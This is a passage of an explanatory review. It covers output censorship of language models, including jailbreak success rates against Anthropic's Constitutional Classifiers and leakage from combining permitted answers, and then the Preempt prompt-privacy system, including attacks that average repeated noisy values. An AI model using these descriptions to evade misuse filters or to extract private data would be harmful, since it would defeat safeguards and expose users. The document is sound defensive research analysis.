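The comparison describes the problem well but makes it look easier to solve than it is. Statisticians usually want to know about a whole population, so noise that hides one person does little harm to their results. In AI safety, an honest user may need the same fact that a developer wants to hide from an attacker, and noise hides it from both.

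Differential privacy also limits what an output adds about one person, whatever an attacker already knows. With information censorship, the developer has to decide in advance what attackers might know, because the leakage depends on it. If a model makes someone certain of a forbidden conclusion, the leakage is 0.69 for an attacker who started at 50% and 4.6 for one who started at 1%. A guarantee for well-informed attackers might not cover beginners. A guarantee for beginners can also fail for experts, who may be able to reach the conclusion from a hint that means nothing to a beginner.

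The worst-case leakage is just as hard to determine. Testing can find questions that leak a lot, but it can't rule out a worse one that nobody has tried. If tests put the worst case at 0.4 when it is really 0.8, the random defense will answer half the time instead of a quarter, and leak up to twice the intended limit. The developer also has to specify which conclusions are forbidden. That is easy in a multiple-choice test, but for open-ended questions it means judging texts by their meaning, the problem addressed by the earlier impossibility theorem.

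### From test answers to practical ability

Even a developer that could perfectly measure what people learn wouldn't know how much harm they could do with it. Experts didn't consider WMDP's questions explicitly dangerous, and picking the right option out of four is much easier than carrying out difficult laboratory work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested practical ability in a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly change whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. The few earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were mostly short or had at most ten participants. Hong and colleagues registered their analysis plan before they knew who had received which kind of help, which makes it harder to pick a favorable result afterwards.

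This trial is decent evidence against treating a rise in test scores as a rise in danger. If novices gained no clear benefit from a model's help, a few hints from permitted answers probably wouldn't have helped them much either. But a trial of this size can miss a modest effect, and the models used date from mid-2025, so today's are much more capable. The trial also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who already have the practical skills and may lack only the knowledge.

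### Filters in practice

Deployed filters have done better than the theory might suggest. In early 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced filters called Constitutional Classifiers. It trained them on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. The filters increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points. A newer version, from January 2026, judges each answer together with the prompt, which the filters in Glukhov's first theorems could not do.

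These results are a strong argument against giving up on machine learning filters, because a developer that can stop most jailbreaks while refusing few honest requests has good reason to do so even without a guarantee. But they don't refute the paper on leakage, because the tests count forbidden outputs and so measure success against security adversaries. Testing the paper's thesis would require measuring how much people can learn from the answers these filters allow, including answers from separate conversations.

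Anthropic regards the problem as unsolved. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that general release would wait for better filters against misuse. He argues that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them, and that good choices can make the risks very small, though never zero.

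Glukhov would presumably agree that testing is important, but would want the tests to measure leakage as well as jailbreaks. The pause is evidence that Anthropic's filters weren't yet good enough for its newest models. Ordinary jailbreaks would be enough to justify the pause, so it isn't evidence that combinations of permitted answers were the reason.

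## Protecting private data in prompts, 2024 to 2026

Glukhov's papers on filtering treat the user as a possible attacker. This later work is about protecting users from the company that runs the model, which they can't trust with their data. People put salaries, medical results and customer records into prompts, and the company may store them or lose them in a breach. Differentially private training, as in *Augment then Smooth*, doesn't help because it protects only the data used to train the model.

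Preempt is a program that disguises the sensitive parts of a prompt before the prompt leaves the user's side. Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Prϵϵmpt*, which they presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in San Diego in February 2026. Amrita Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and Divyam Anshumaan contributed equally, so one can't tell which ideas are Glukhov's. The project probably began as a workshop paper, since its CleverHans entry is dated 2024 and has "workshop" in the citation key. That entry doesn't yet list Mihir Bellare, a cryptographer who co-wrote a 2009 paper on the kind of encryption Preempt uses.

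One alternative is to delete the sensitive parts of the prompt, which is safe but useless if the question is about them. Another is cryptography, which can let a company run its model on encrypted text, but a leading method takes over sixteen minutes for one run of BERT, a small language model from 2018.

### From prompt to answer

In their conference slides, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use the example of Kaiser Soze, who is 50, earns $500,000 a year and wants a retirement plan.

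1. A language model on the user's side labels the name, the age and the salary as sensitive.
2. Preempt replaces all three. The prompt is now about Marcus Chen, who is 48 and earns $485,000.
3. The company's model recommends a plan for Marcus Chen.
4. Preempt finds the name in the answer and changes it back to Kaiser Soze. It leaves the age and salary alone, so Soze gets advice meant for a 48-year-old on $485,000.

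In most prompts, a name or card number affects the answer only through its format. For example, a letter can be translated just as well if the name Kaiser is replaced with Marcus. Preempt therefore uses format-preserving encryption, which turns a 16-digit card number into another 16-digit number. The encryption works like a secret shuffle of all valid values of one type, which anyone with the key can undo. For names, Preempt numbers 1,000 first names and 1,000 surnames, encrypts the six-digit number that represents a full name, and looks up the name that matches the result. With the same key, a value always gets the same substitute, so the company can tell that two prompts concern the same person, but not who that person is.

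Keeping the format of the private data is important. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find facts in 31 short texts, such as details of a customer's order. With format-preserving encryption, every restored answer was correct. With ordinary encryption, which replaces each item with a random string, 71% were correct. Substitutes of the wrong length gave 77%, a difference of only two cases.

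### Noise that favors nearby numbers

Encrypting an age would ruin a question about retirement, because the answer depends on roughly how old the person is. Preempt adds random noise instead. If the true value is x, it picks each possible output i with a probability proportional to

e^(−|x − i|ε/2)

Suppose you are 46 and ε is 1. Because 50 is four years away from 46, Preempt is only about 0.14 (e^(−2)) times as likely to output 50 as 46. It outputs your exact age about a quarter of the time, and an age within two years of it about 72% of the time. A smaller ε spreads the outputs more widely.

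This satisfies metric differential privacy, a relaxed form of differential privacy in which the protection depends on how far apart two values are:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε × distance between x and x′) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

At ε = 1, a result can be at most 2.7 times as likely for someone aged 46 as for someone aged 47. For ages 46 and 56, the limit is about 22,000 times, which is almost no restriction. The method hides a person's exact age but deliberately reveals whether they are young or old, because the model can't give a sensible answer without the rough value.

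If a prompt contains several such numbers, Preempt divides ε equally among them, so each gets more noise. Users can reduce this extra noise by specifying how the numbers are related. If the prompt gives both a monthly and an annual salary, for example, Preempt can add noise to the monthly figure and multiply the result by twelve. This keeps the two figures consistent without using any more of ε.

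### Why Preempt keeps no records

Preempt keeps only a fixed-size key for each user, who can restore answers in any order, as often as necessary. A table of every real item and its substitute would let it restore even ages and salaries, but Preempt avoids keeping one because someone could steal the private data in it. European and Californian law may also entitle people to have their entries deleted, after which Preempt couldn't restore old answers.

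Preempt can't identify which names in an answer came from the prompt. If the model recommends a book, for example, Preempt may try to restore the author's name and change it to a different one. The user can prevent this by supplying the original prompt again.

### The privacy theorem

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define privacy with a game. An adversary chooses two prompts with the same structure, perhaps identical except for an age, then sees a disguised version of one and guesses which it was. The adversary's advantage is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one. It is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for someone who is always right. The main theorem is

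advantage ≤ e^(lε) + a negligible amount

where l is the largest difference between matching numbers in the two prompts, and the negligible amount covers the chance of breaking the encryption.

The bound as printed guarantees nothing, because the advantage cannot exceed 1 and e^(lε) is always at least 1. The theorem would also hold for a program that sent every prompt unchanged. The bound appears in the 2025 preprint and again in the conference paper and slides.

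The mistake is in the theorem rather than the method. Metric differential privacy implies a bound that does mean something:

advantage ≤ (e^(lε) − 1) / (e^(lε) + 1) + a negligible amount

Because Preempt divides ε among the numbers in a prompt, this bound covers prompts with several numbers. If ε is 1 and two prompts differ by one year of age, the adversary's advantage is at most about 0.46. For ages 46 and 50, the bound is a weak 0.96, but in practice the noise protects better than the bound guarantees. An adversary who knew the person was either 46 or 50 would guess correctly about 82% of the time.

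### Tests on four tasks

The main tests used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, both released in 2024 and now several generations old. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also compared Preempt on some tasks with Papillon, a 2024 system that offers no formal guarantee. In Papillon, a small local model rewrites the prompt without personal details, sends it to a stronger remote model, and uses the reply.

For translation, they replaced names, ages or sums of money in single English sentences. The scores below measure how much GPT-4o's translations overlap with a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

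| Language and item | Original | Preempt | Papillon |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, names | 0.287 | 0.278 | 0.175 |
| German, ages | 0.243 | 0.231 | 0.135 |
| German, money | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.153 |
| French, names | 0.432 | 0.419 | 0.290 |
| French, ages | 0.480 | 0.479 | 0.409 |
| French, money | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.299 |

Preempt had very little effect on scores here. With Gemini 1.5, the disguised sentences scored slightly higher than the originals in five of the six cases, probably by chance. Papillon did much worse on most items, partly because the remote model often added unwanted text. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a better setup might have improved Papillon's results.

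The model also answered every retrieval question correctly, whether it had to find a fact or compare credit card balances. But noise can reverse the order of two similar balances, so a perfect score on a few dozen generated questions doesn't rule out such errors.

The long-document test asked questions about book and film summaries, averaging 534 words, with the characters' names disguised. With Preempt, GPT-4o's restored answers had a similarity of 0.934 to its answers on the original text, compared with 0.854 for Papillon. Irrelevant answers scored about 0.15. This comparison favors Preempt, because Papillon sent the remote model a question without the summary. Papillon also protected the names poorly, since 80% of its rewritten prompts still contained characters' identities.

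Financial questions are the hardest test because their answers depend directly on the noisy numbers. GPT-4o had to calculate figures from company reports over several turns of conversation. An error of 0.04 means an answer is off by 4%.

| ε | Median error | Error at the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.400 | 4.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.078 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.041 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.87 |
| No noise | 0 | 12.67 |

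At ε = 2, half the answers were within 2.4% of the correct figure, which is accurate enough for a rough estimate but not for accounting. At ε = 0.1, the typical answer was useless. A quarter of the answers were badly wrong at every setting, even without noise, so GPT-4o itself often caused the errors. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that noise prevents extreme answers, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

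### Missed items and revealing context

Preempt protects only what it recognizes. The team trained its own detector, which scored close to 100% on most kinds of item in a held-out part of the dataset it was trained on. It did less well elsewhere. In the book and film summaries it found 92% of the names, and with about eight names per summary, that leaves roughly two missed names for every three summaries. In the translation comparison it found 97% of the sensitive items, against 71% for Papillon. (The conference paper mistakenly describes these figures as leakage.)

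A second theorem is meant to cover items the detector misses, but it treats them as information the adversary is allowed to have. It therefore holds even if the detector overlooks a user's card number and the company receives it. It also has the same vacuous bound as the main theorem.

Even a perfect detector wouldn't be enough, because a prompt can be private without containing any sensitive item. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give the example "My neighbor is in an abusive marriage" and leave such cases to future work. The summaries probably have this problem too, since anyone who knows the plot of a famous film can recognize the film even with the characters renamed.

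*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) raises a more general objection to differential privacy for prompts. Differential privacy makes a prompt hard to distinguish from similar ones, but an adversary can still learn whatever all of those prompts have in common. For example, changing every age and salary in a prompt about a divorce doesn't hide the divorce. It is also unclear which prompts should count as similar.

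The method in *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) avoids relying on a detector by randomly changing characters throughout the prompt. A language model then tries to reconstruct the text, and recovers many common words but few rare ones, which are more likely to be names or other identifying details. This would do little to protect the neighbor, since "abusive" and "marriage" are common words.

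### Asking about the same numbers again

Because Preempt has no memory, it also adds fresh noise to your salary each time you mention it. A company that sees many noisy versions can combine them to get close to the real figure. Glukhov's leakage paper covers the same problem with answers, which can reveal little separately but a lot together.

Li, Zhao and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, an independent evaluation from November 2026. They invented small businesses with known prices and costs, then disguised those numbers with their own implementation of the money functions in Preempt's released code. Their attacker tried to estimate a product's profit margin to within five percentage points. It knew how the disguise worked, had typical figures for each industry, and could tell which prompts came from the same business.

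At ε = 2, the attacker succeeded 18.9% of the time after one prompt, no better than guessing from industry figures, and 51.1% of the time after 16 prompts. Over the same number of prompts, the success rate rose by 16.7 percentage points at ε = 1 and 8.3 at ε = 0.5, although the 8.3-point increase wasn't confirmed in every follow-up test. Even with a single prompt at ε = 2, the attacker estimated 38.2% of costs to within a tenth, compared with 16% by guessing.

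The businesses were synthetic, so the exact rates may not carry over to real ones. But the basic effect doesn't depend on the details, because averaging removes independent noise from any number that stays the same.

Li and colleagues also found a flaw in the released code, which sets the range of possible outputs based on the private number itself before adding noise. A value of 99 can produce the output 2, but a value of 100 can't, so anyone who sees a 2 knows the true value is below 100. No finite ε bounds this leak, so even the corrected theorem fails for this code. The ranges can also distort numbers enough to make answers based on them, such as pricing advice, useless. In one example at ε = 1, a jacket that cost $90.01 and sold for $104.03 became one that cost $81 and sold for $298, which raised the margin from 13% to 73%.

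Fixing the range in advance would close the second leak. Two of Preempt's authors, Anshumaan and Somesh Jha, have developed a remedy for the first without Glukhov. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes their system, RootGuard, which adds noise to each private number once and reuses the result. If a service asks for your height, your weight and then your body mass index, RootGuard calculates the index from the noisy height and weight. The service learns nothing beyond those first noisy values, however many questions it asks.

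They tested this on eight medical formulas with data from a US health survey. When each request got fresh noise, an attacker's average error in estimating the private values fell from 21.8% after one request to 6.2% after 16. With RootGuard, further requests didn't help the attacker. RootGuard also gave more accurate medical scores for the same total ε, with an error of 7.8% instead of 20.3%, because it doesn't have to divide ε among repeated releases.

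RootGuard's drawback is that it has to store the noisy values, which Preempt's designers wanted to avoid. This is a minor burden within one conversation, but a business that asks about the same costs every month would need to keep the values for years, along with the real number each one stands for.
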